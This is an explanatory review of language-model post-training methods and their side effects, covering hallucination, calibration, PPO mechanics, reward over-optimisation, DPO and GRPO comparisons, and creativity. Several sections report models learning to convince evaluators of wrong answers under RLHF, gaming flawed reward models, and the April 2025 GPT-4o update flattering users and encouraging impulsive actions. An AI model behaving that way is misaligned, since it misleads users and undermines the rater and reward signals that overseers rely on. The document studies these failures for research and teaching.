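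### Making wrong answers convincing

A wrong answer can please a rater through persuasive argument as well as through sycophancy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In QuALITY, the model reads a long story, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem. They report that RLHF made the models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, so evaluators accepted more wrong answers. They also stress that they did not set out to train the models to mislead, whereas earlier studies used rewards designed to be easy to exploit.

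That last claim is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the QuALITY stories to under 500 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story.

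A model in this position can learn to sound right but can't learn to answer correctly. In the critics' reruns of the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The SFT model they started from had already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases. The first author of the original paper told the critics that human judges in earlier research hadn't read the full story either. The critics reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument.

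They then repeated one of the QuALITY experiments using the full stories and written reasoning. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that had room for the full stories, and made several smaller corrections. The table compares accuracy before and after RLHF. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Set-up | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
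| Corrected | 49% | 72% |

With the story available, the reward and the accuracy rose together. But the critique goes too far in saying the missing text was entirely responsible for the original result. When the critics put the shortened stories back and kept their other changes, accuracy barely improved as the reward rose, but it didn't fall. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or another difference between the experiments.

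The critics reran only one experiment and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found milder problems in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and the limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read. They did not train a corrected model for that task. A commenter quoted in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* concludes that the original paper supports only a much weaker claim, that a faulty version of RLHF might produce a misleading model.

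That weaker claim still matters because raters, like a reward model without the story, often lack the information they need to check an answer. A contractor comparing two explanations of a tax rule, without the time or knowledge to look it up, can only judge how convincing they are. The corrected experiment suggests that RLHF improves accuracy when that information is available, and the original one shows what can happen when it isn't. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

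### Inventing facts

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that SFT can cause hallucinations. According to The Decoder, one type he distinguished occurs when a model completes a familiar pattern without expressing its uncertainty.

Goldberg sets out the argument in more detail. Suppose a demonstration answers a factual question. If the base model already has the fact, SFT teaches it to answer from the facts it has. If it doesn't, SFT still rewards it for producing the answer. The model may simply memorise that fact, which does little harm, but if it generalises, it learns to answer confidently whether or not it has the relevant fact. The people who write demonstrations can't avoid this because they don't know which facts the model has.

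One of Karpathy's slides shows a demonstration that explains the economic term *monopsony* and cites a 2013 article to support a claim about employers in retail and fast food. The article's title, however, is about the pay of executives and financial professionals. A model that has never read the article can learn from this demonstration that such a claim ends with two surnames and a year, but not when the citation is appropriate.

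Gekhman and colleagues tested Schulman's argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying how many of the facts in the fine-tuning data were new to the model. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, it became more likely to make mistakes about facts it already knew. These results support the argument and suggest stopping fine-tuning early or leaving unfamiliar facts out of the data.

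It also matters for current pipelines, where the demonstrations often come from another model, as with Olmo 3. Goldberg warned in 2023 that the teacher and student models contain different knowledge, so the student learns to state facts it doesn't have and may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

One reader of his post cited InstructGPT's results as evidence against the argument. In OpenAI's human ratings, the SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the RLHF models. Another reader replied that those figures combine all model sizes, and that SFT models hallucinated less than RLHF models only at the largest size, by a small margin. But the ratings don't really test Schulman's argument, which concerns questions that a model must answer from memory. They cover tasks such as summarising a text, where a hallucination is anything that isn't in the text. On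 these tasks, Ouyang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 21 per cent for InstructGPT and 41 per cent for GPT-3.

TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions come closer. OpenAI automatically scored whether each answer was true and whether it was also informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but not as informative. The table gives the percentages for the 175-billion-parameter models, first with six sample questions and answers in the prompt, then with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

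| Model | True | True and informative | True, with instruction | True and informative, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 28 | 25 | 44 | 24 |
| SFT | 52 | 27 | 85 | 21 |
| RLHF | 76 | 75 | 94 | 59 |
| RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 71 | 69 | 61 | 32 |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the additional true answers were uninformative. RLHF produced true answers that were also informative. This fits the view that SFT can teach a model to avoid questions but not when to avoid them. The automatic scores may exaggerate RLHF's improvement, since Ouyang and colleagues describe its gains in human ratings on the same test as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

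Schulman's proposed solution was to use reinforcement learning to reward a model for admitting ignorance. This assumes that the model can tell what it knows, which the table gives some reason to doubt. The instruction reduced the RLHF model's false answers by 19 percentage points, but it also reduced true and informative answers by 16 points. On balance, nearly half of the additional refusals replaced good answers. Some excess caution is expected because the instruction demanded complete certainty, but a model with a precise sense of its own knowledge would have given up fewer good answers.

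Goldberg notes that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it, so developers may first have to teach the phrase with SFT. He suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for declining to answer and a strong penalty for a wrong answer, but admits that the balance is hard to get right.

Common benchmarks do nothing of the kind. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.05 points and honesty is worth nothing. With a penalty of $c$ points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

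$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

so a penalty of 3 points makes it worthwhile to answer only above 75 per cent confidence. The usual RLVR reward has the same flaw as these benchmarks. It treats an admission of ignorance like a mistake, so training on it should make a model guess whenever it has any chance of success.

### Confidence after post-training

A penalty of this kind works best if the model's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives a 70 per cent probability are right about 70 per cent of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration by fitting the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the text. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but that the match was much worse after post-training.

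The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows how this can happen. Suppose a calibrated base model gives two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and the reward for the first is 0.2 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the first answer rises to 94.5 per cent. That answer is still correct in only 70 per cent of such cases, so the model is badly overconfident. But a single sampled answer is right 68 per cent of the time instead of 58, because the model picks the likelier answer more often. Someone who reads one answer is therefore more likely to get a correct one, although the model's probabilities are a worse guide to how far to trust it.

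SFT can also raise confidence. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly their largest models divided probability between the two versions of paired sentences. In one test of gender stereotypes, an unbiased model would divide it equally, giving an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy was 0.74 for GPT-3, 0.50 for the SFT model, 0.62 for the RLHF model and 0.74 for the RLHF model trained with pretraining text mixed in. Neither sentence in a pair is the correct one, so these tests measure certainty rather than calibration. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias itself, and thought the tuned models might just be more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices matched a stereotype.

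## Why the RLHF stage is hard to train

In 2023 Karpathy advised developers to try prompting first and SFT second, and put reward models and RLHF in an "Expert / fragile / research zone". SFT is easier to control because its data stay the same throughout training and people can read them beforehand. In RLHF, the model trains on its own answers and a second, imperfect model scores them, so the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

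### One step of PPO

PPO, the usual algorithm for classical RLHF, works with four models. Reinforcement learning researchers call the one in training the *policy*.

| Model | What it supplies | Usual starting point | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | the answers | SFT model | yes |
| Reference model | probabilities for the KL penalty | SFT model | no |
| Reward model | one score per answer | fitted to human comparisons | no |
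| Value model | a forecast of the reward still to come | reward model | yes |

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an experiment in which OpenAI had trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In their version, each step starts with the policy writing summaries for a batch of 512 posts at a temperature of 0.7. The reward model reads each finished summary and returns a score at the last token. The program then subtracts the KL penalty token by token, so the reward for token $t$ is

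$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \mathbb{1}[t = n]\; r_\phi(x,y)$$

The last term adds the reward model's score at the final token only.

Since the score arrives only at the end, it doesn't show which words earned it. The value model addresses this by forecasting, before each token, how much reward is still to come. Let $V_t$ be the forecast before token $t$, with a value of zero after the last token. The surprise at each token is $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, and the token's *advantage* is a weighted sum of the surprises from that point on:

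$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose a three-token answer has a score of 2.0 and forecasts of 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9. Ignoring the KL penalty, the surprises are 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1. With Huang and colleagues' setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages are 0.92, 0.55 and 1.1. The second token lowered the forecast, but it still gets credit because the final score was higher than forecast. With $\lambda = 0$, its advantage would be −0.5, so an error in the value model would directly distort the policy update. With $\lambda = 1$, each token's advantage is the final score minus the forecast, which avoids that bias but makes the signal noisier.

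The program finally changes the policy's weights to raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower that of tokens with negative ones. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token that starts at a probability of 10 per cent, there is no further gain from raising a good token above 12 per cent or lowering a bad one below 8 per cent. This *clipping* discourages large changes based on a single batch. The value model learns at the same time by reducing its squared forecasting error. Huang and colleagues made four updates per batch before sampling new answers, and a full run used a million answers, or about 1,950 batches.

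### Where the step can fail

Small programming choices can spoil a training run. Many developers use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. Training ignores that token, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens. They also gave a fixed score of −1 to any answer without an end marker, because the reward model learns to score only at that marker and its outputs elsewhere are meaningless. In one of their examples, the outputs before the end marker ranged from about −7 to 0.2, while the valid score was 0.65.

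They also switched off *dropout*, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. This makes the KL penalty unreliable and shifts $\rho_t$ away from 1 before any update.

Memory is another problem. The policy, value, reference and reward models together take up about 56 gigabytes if each has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter. Training the policy and value models adds much more than that. For their 6.9-billion-parameter runs, Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models out of GPU memory, even on machines with eight H100s.

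PPO training can fail even when the code is correct. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran a plain version of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The reward rose and the training loss stabilized, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers better. The policy had learned fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly. The warning signs were longer answers, a growing KL divergence and falling perplexity, which meant that the policy was assigning higher probability to its own text. Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring these measures instead of the reward.

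They then tested many published fixes one at a time. Limiting extreme rewards kept training stable for a while, but the same patterns appeared in longer runs. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability. The entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probabilities, was very sensitive to its settings. Training the value model before the policy made early training steadier. Starting PPO from a base model without SFT failed badly, and the model's command of language deteriorated.

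Training with the final recipe, PPO-max, stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human raters preferred the RLHF model 62 per cent of the time and the SFT model 5 per cent. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent.

Settings from one project don't necessarily suit another.

| Setting | Zheng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
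|---|---|---|
| Task | Chinese and English chat | summaries of Reddit posts |
| Policy's learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000003 |
| Answers sampled per batch | 128 | 512 |
| KL penalty weight | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rescaling of rewards | yes, with clipping | optional; gave shorter, less preferred summaries |

Huang and colleagues trained each model size four times with different random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. But two of the four runs with 1 billion parameters reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. These models had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet both runs scored higher than the good runs on the training objective, which is reward minus the KL penalty. A poor reward model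 may have contributed, because the smallest one agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the larger ones.

### Disagreement among raters

A reward model learns from people's choices, and people disagree. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons, which limits how well any model can predict an individual's choice. If every comparison is equally hard and each contractor picks the more popular answer 84 per cent of the time, two contractors agree 73 per cent of the time and a perfect reward model is right 84 per cent of the time. If instead 46 per cent of comparisons are obvious and contractors choose at random on the rest, they still agree 73 per cent of the time, but a perfect model is right only 73 per cent of the time. The true limit is between these two figures, and more data can't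 raise it.

Huang and colleagues' largest reward model predicted 69 per cent of raters' choices on held-out summaries. Its accuracy ranged from 63 to 77 per cent across batches of labels, and their smallest model did no better than chance on one batch. Accuracy also varied with the confidence raters recorded on a scale from 1 to 9. It was 79.5 per cent at level 1, about 58 per cent in the middle of the scale and 76.5 per cent at level 9.

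Huang and colleagues were puzzled that the reward model did so well at "very low" confidence. The most likely explanation is that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. This would also explain why level 5, which would mean no preference, is missing from their results. If so, the reward model did well when raters had a clear preference and only slightly better than chance when their preference was weak.

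Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out in a large dataset, but lasting differences in their tastes don't, and can lead to preference collapse. Chaudhari and colleagues add that the people who evaluate the finished model may not be the ones whose choices were used to train it. They also argue that accurate reward models would need impractical amounts of feedback. With less feedback, a reward model has to extrapolate when it scores texts unlike any that people compared.

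Zheng and colleagues found such mistakes in the cases where their reward models disagreed most with human raters. In one case, a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. Raters preferred an answer that asked for more details, while the reward model gave a higher score to one that confidently described kleicha as a porridge. They also found that a reward model was about as accurate after a fifth of its training as after all of it, but PPO worked poorly with the less trained version. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore an incomplete test of whether a reward model is fit for use in PPO.

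### How true quality rises and then falls

*Reward over-optimisation* is training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means a better answer. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Measuring over-optimisation with people would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

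They did this either with PPO or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the answer with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ by method, and $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

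The table uses the reinforcement learning formula with the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. A score of zero represents the average quality of the initial model's answers.

| KL divergence | $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 196 | 14 | −0.78 |

Quality peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, at a KL divergence of about 20 in this example. It falls back to zero at 148, and beyond that the trained model is worse than the one it started from. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress. A slightly better reward model makes a large difference. If $\beta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak rises from 1.79 to 3.09 and moves to a KL divergence of about 106. In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had smaller values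 of $\beta$.

Best-of-$n$ can hardly move that far from the model it samples from, because its KL divergence from that model is only about $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.8 for 16 answers, and a divergence of 20 would take more than a billion answers. Best-of-16, which had the highest win rate in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation test, therefore has little room to over-optimise.

For true quality to fall as the proxy score rises, the reward model must misjudge unusual answers. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where readers want more. Noise alone would not cause the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Half the gain in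 score is noise, but quality still rises.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the size of the policy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but training on the same data four times didn't. A larger policy started out better and improved less, but over-optimised by about the same amount.

They found that the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early, since the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found the penalty critical at a weight of 0.05 but noted that Anthropic had seen little effect at 0.001. Both findings can hold, because stopping early works only if someone knows when to stop, while a penalty automatically slows the model's drift from its starting point. In *Failure Modes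 of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a KL penalty stayed stable, but training with an entropy term and no reference model led to severe over-optimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

The experiment leaves out rater error, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Human raters can choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, so real over-optimisation could start earlier than it does in these curves.

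### Later tests and diminishing returns

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can begin to decline before the first pass through the data is complete.

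Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the possible gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 8.7, so a KL divergence above 8.7 can't raise the limit of about 4.17 standard deviations. Doubling the data raises it only to 4.33.

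Aouad and colleagues tested the role of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, a difference too small for a statistical test to distinguish. For larger proxies, the square-root curve fitted better. Both curves imply steeply diminishing returns, so that finding is more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the gold model's choices. The study only selected or reweighted existing answers, so it did not test PPO itself, and it used no human raters.

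Training a model with RLHF also brings diminishing returns. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters, mostly for reasoning tasks. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one helped, but going from four to 16 added little. With more than 200,000 training prompts, the reward kept rising while results on maths and programming benchmarks soon levelled off. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF fell from 4.4 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 per cent for a 200-billion-parameter one.

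Some of this decline is expected, since a stronger model has less room to improve and the largest policy was much bigger than its reward model. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model cause the decline, and two other results support this. Their larger reward model improved reasoning but did worse than the smaller one on a general chat test, perhaps because it had fitted the noise in people's preferences. Olmo 3 Think, whose RLVR rewards came largely from automatic checks, kept improving when its developers extended the training. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that reward quality matters more than any general limit on reinforcement learning.

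### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in how the rewards are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer 0.3 points less than a frank one, and user ratings give it 0.5 points more. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward,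 the flattering answer scores 0.14 points lower overall. If they make up 40 per cent, it scores 0.02 points higher.

Offline evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy and released the model anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it mostly measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

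### PPO compared with DPO and GRPO

Newer methods need fewer models during training.

| Method | Models needed during training |
|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | policy, reference, reward, value |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy, reference, reward |
| DPO | policy, reference |
| GRPO with an automatic checker and no KL penalty | policy |

DPO is simpler than PPO and needs less compute, but PPO has done better in most controlled comparisons. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead on all the tasks they tested, including competitive programming. They argue that DPO can favour answers unlike any in the preference data. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Both generally did become less likely in Huang and colleagues' DPO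 runs, and the lost probability must go to texts that raters never compared. When trained on the same data in the same order, DPO's implicit reward also predicted raters' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, at all three model sizes.

PPO's advantage over DPO can be small, though. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by Ivison and colleagues, found gains from PPO of up to 2.5 per cent in maths and 1.2 per cent in general tasks, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 per cent. A team with a limited budget may therefore gain more from better preference data than from switching to PPO.

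Hou and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of maths, science, programming and general knowledge. The SFT model scored 50.7.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The choice of algorithm barely affected these scores. However, GRPO was less stable, and Hou and colleagues had to shrink its negative rewards to keep training steady. The GRPO-trained model also moved further from the SFT model and wrote longer answers. GRPO therefore saves memory by omitting the value model, but loses some of PPO's stability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still lists PPO as an important baseline, despite the computation required for repeated sampling and value estimation.

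### What is routine in 2026

The Allen Institute has published data and code for both Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, so other teams can now copy their full training recipes. Both use DPO where InstructGPT used a reward model and PPO. SFT and DPO are now routine engineering. RLVR for maths and code is nearly routine for a team with enough GPUs, although even Olmo 3's developers had crashes and repeated runs.

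Training on a learned reward for open-ended tasks is still difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names unstable optimisation, reward hacking and distribution shift (the policy's outputs drifting away from the text on which the reward model is accurate) as central concerns of RLHF. Published code and tested settings have mainly helped with unstable optimisation, so Karpathy's "research territory" still describes the reward but no longer the algorithm. A small team that wants a model to write better stories can run PPO or GRPO from existing code, but it has no automatic way to check whether a story is good, and it can't tell from a rising reward when to stop. It still needs people to read the stories during training, preferably people whose ratings were not used to train the reward model.

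## Whether creativity and reliability trade off

Psychologists usually call something creative if it is both new and good. Random output meets only the first condition. Raising a model's temperature makes its output more random, but more creative only if enough of the new answers are good.

An answer can be new compared with the model's other answers to the same prompt, which per-input diversity measures, or compared with everything that people and other models have written, which is closer to what people mean by originality. A model can have either quality without the other. It could give every user the same original poem, or pick at random from a thousand stock greeting-card verses. Most experiments measure diversity, because judging originality requires someone who knows what already exists.

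### The argument and its missing premise

The argument for a trade-off is that a reliable model puts nearly all its probability on answers known to be good, while a creative model has to put some on unusual answers. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability given to unusual answers has to come from the safe ones.

The conclusion follows only if the unusual answers are the bad ones. Suppose a base model can give ten common good answers to a prompt, 100 unusual good ones and 400 bad ones, with the probabilities in the first row of the table. Training can make this model perfectly reliable in two ways.

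| | Common good answers | Unusual good answers | Bad answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 40% | 7.1 bits |
| Bad answers removed | 83% | 17% | 0% | 4.5 bits |
| Only common answers kept | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.3 bits |

In the second row, the bad answers' probability goes to the good ones in proportion, so reliability rises from 60 to 100 per cent and unusual good answers become *more* frequent. Entropy still falls by more than a third. If $q$ is the share of good answers, the total entropy is

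$$H = h(q) + q\,H_{\text{good}} + (1-q)\,H_{\text{bad}}$$

where $h(q)$ is the entropy of the split between good and bad, and the other two terms measure the spread within each group. Removing the bad answers eliminates the first and last terms and leaves $H_{\text{good}}$ as it was. A drop in entropy therefore doesn't show that a model has become less creative.

A weaker version of the argument holds, because developers often can't tell a good unusual answer from a bad one. Suppose 95 per cent of conventional story ideas work but only 30 per cent of strange ones do. If a model offers strange ideas a fifth of the time, 82 per cent of its ideas work. A developer who can't filter out the bad strange ideas can raise that figure only by making the model offer fewer strange ones. This trade-off exists because answers are hard to judge, so it should be weak for maths, where a program can recognise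 an unusual correct answer as easily as a common one, and strong for fiction.

### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) presents experimental evidence for a trade-off. It compares Llama 3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four tuned versions of each. Three come from the Tulu 3 pipeline, taken after the SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning stages. The fourth is Meta's Instruct model, trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (further training on the best of several sampled answers). The results therefore apply more to newer methods than to classical RLHF.

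The simplest task was to produce a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly over 1,500 attempts, while the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and the Instruct models gave it most of the time. On a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were at least about ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The SFT models were the least affected. Raising the temperature of the smaller tuned models until their entropy at least matched the base model's did not fix the skew, because much of the extra probability went to outputs that weren't valid numbers.

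People asked for a random number also tend to say 7. It was already the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated a bias from pretraining.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the large Tulu models used the eleven possible numbers more evenly than the large base model did, largely because they avoided repeats. A truly random sequence of this kind has no repeats only about once in 650 tries, but for every tuned model a sequence without repeats was the most common result.

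West and Potts then had the models play two games in which a predictable player loses. One was rock paper scissors. In the other, the model picked a hiding place and an opponent searched one place per round. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played against its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds each model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
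|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tulu after DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tulu, final | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Meta's Instruct | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

The base model did best in every column. In rock paper scissors, the SFT model was close behind, and performance dropped more from SFT to DPO. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

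The opponent in these games had an unrealistic advantage, since a real one would have to work out the pattern from play. West and Potts also used each tuned model's chat template but ran the base models without one, and they sometimes worded the base models' instructions differently. Yun and colleagues found that templates alone can narrow a model's answers, so part of the gap may come from the format rather than the weights.

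The experiment shows that these training recipes make models predictable even where predictability has no benefit, but neither task shows that reliability requires a loss of variety. Every number from 0 to 10 is a valid answer, so a model that always answers 7 and one that gives all eleven numbers equally often are both perfectly reliable.

West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard benchmarks, tended to do worse on tasks that need unpredictability. They raise the possibility of a fundamental trade-off but leave the question open. The correlation can't show whether the trade-off is fundamental, because all ten models descend from two base models, and the same training could raise benchmark scores through one mechanism and narrow the range of answers through another.

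### Original poems and pleasant poems

The poetry experiment comes closer to measuring creativity as defined above. West and Potts took five four-line poems per topic, on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, from each of three 70-billion-parameter models: the base model, the final Tulu model and Meta's Instruct model. People compared random pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into rankings.

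| Contests won, out of four | Base | Tulu, final | Meta's Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original poem | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant poem | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred poem | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the base model's winning poem about coffee, caffeine dances through the speaker's receptors while "neurotransmitters go insane". In contrast, all five of one tuned model's poems about sleep begin with "Softly". Readers' preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08). If the raters who supply data for preference training have similar tastes, a reward model fitted to their choices will score poems higher for being pleasant but not for being original.

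The experiment was small, with 20 poems per model. If the three models were equally original, one of them would win all four contests about once in 27 tries, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. Each contest also counts only the best poem. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference, so a reader would usually have liked a random one less than a tuned model's poem.

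Mohammadi's *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) gave earlier evidence for the same view. It compared base and chat versions of Llama 2, whose chat models did go through classical RLHF. The chat models had lower entropy, and their outputs formed tight clusters and drifted towards a few recurring answers. But Mohammadi defined creativity as variety of wording and meaning, regardless of quality, so a model that stops writing nonsense counts as less creative. The chat models also went through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which caused the change.

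### Counting only the good answers

Shypula and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring variety only among acceptable outputs. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and the versions tuned from them, at two sizes each, using three prompt styles and 32 outputs per task.

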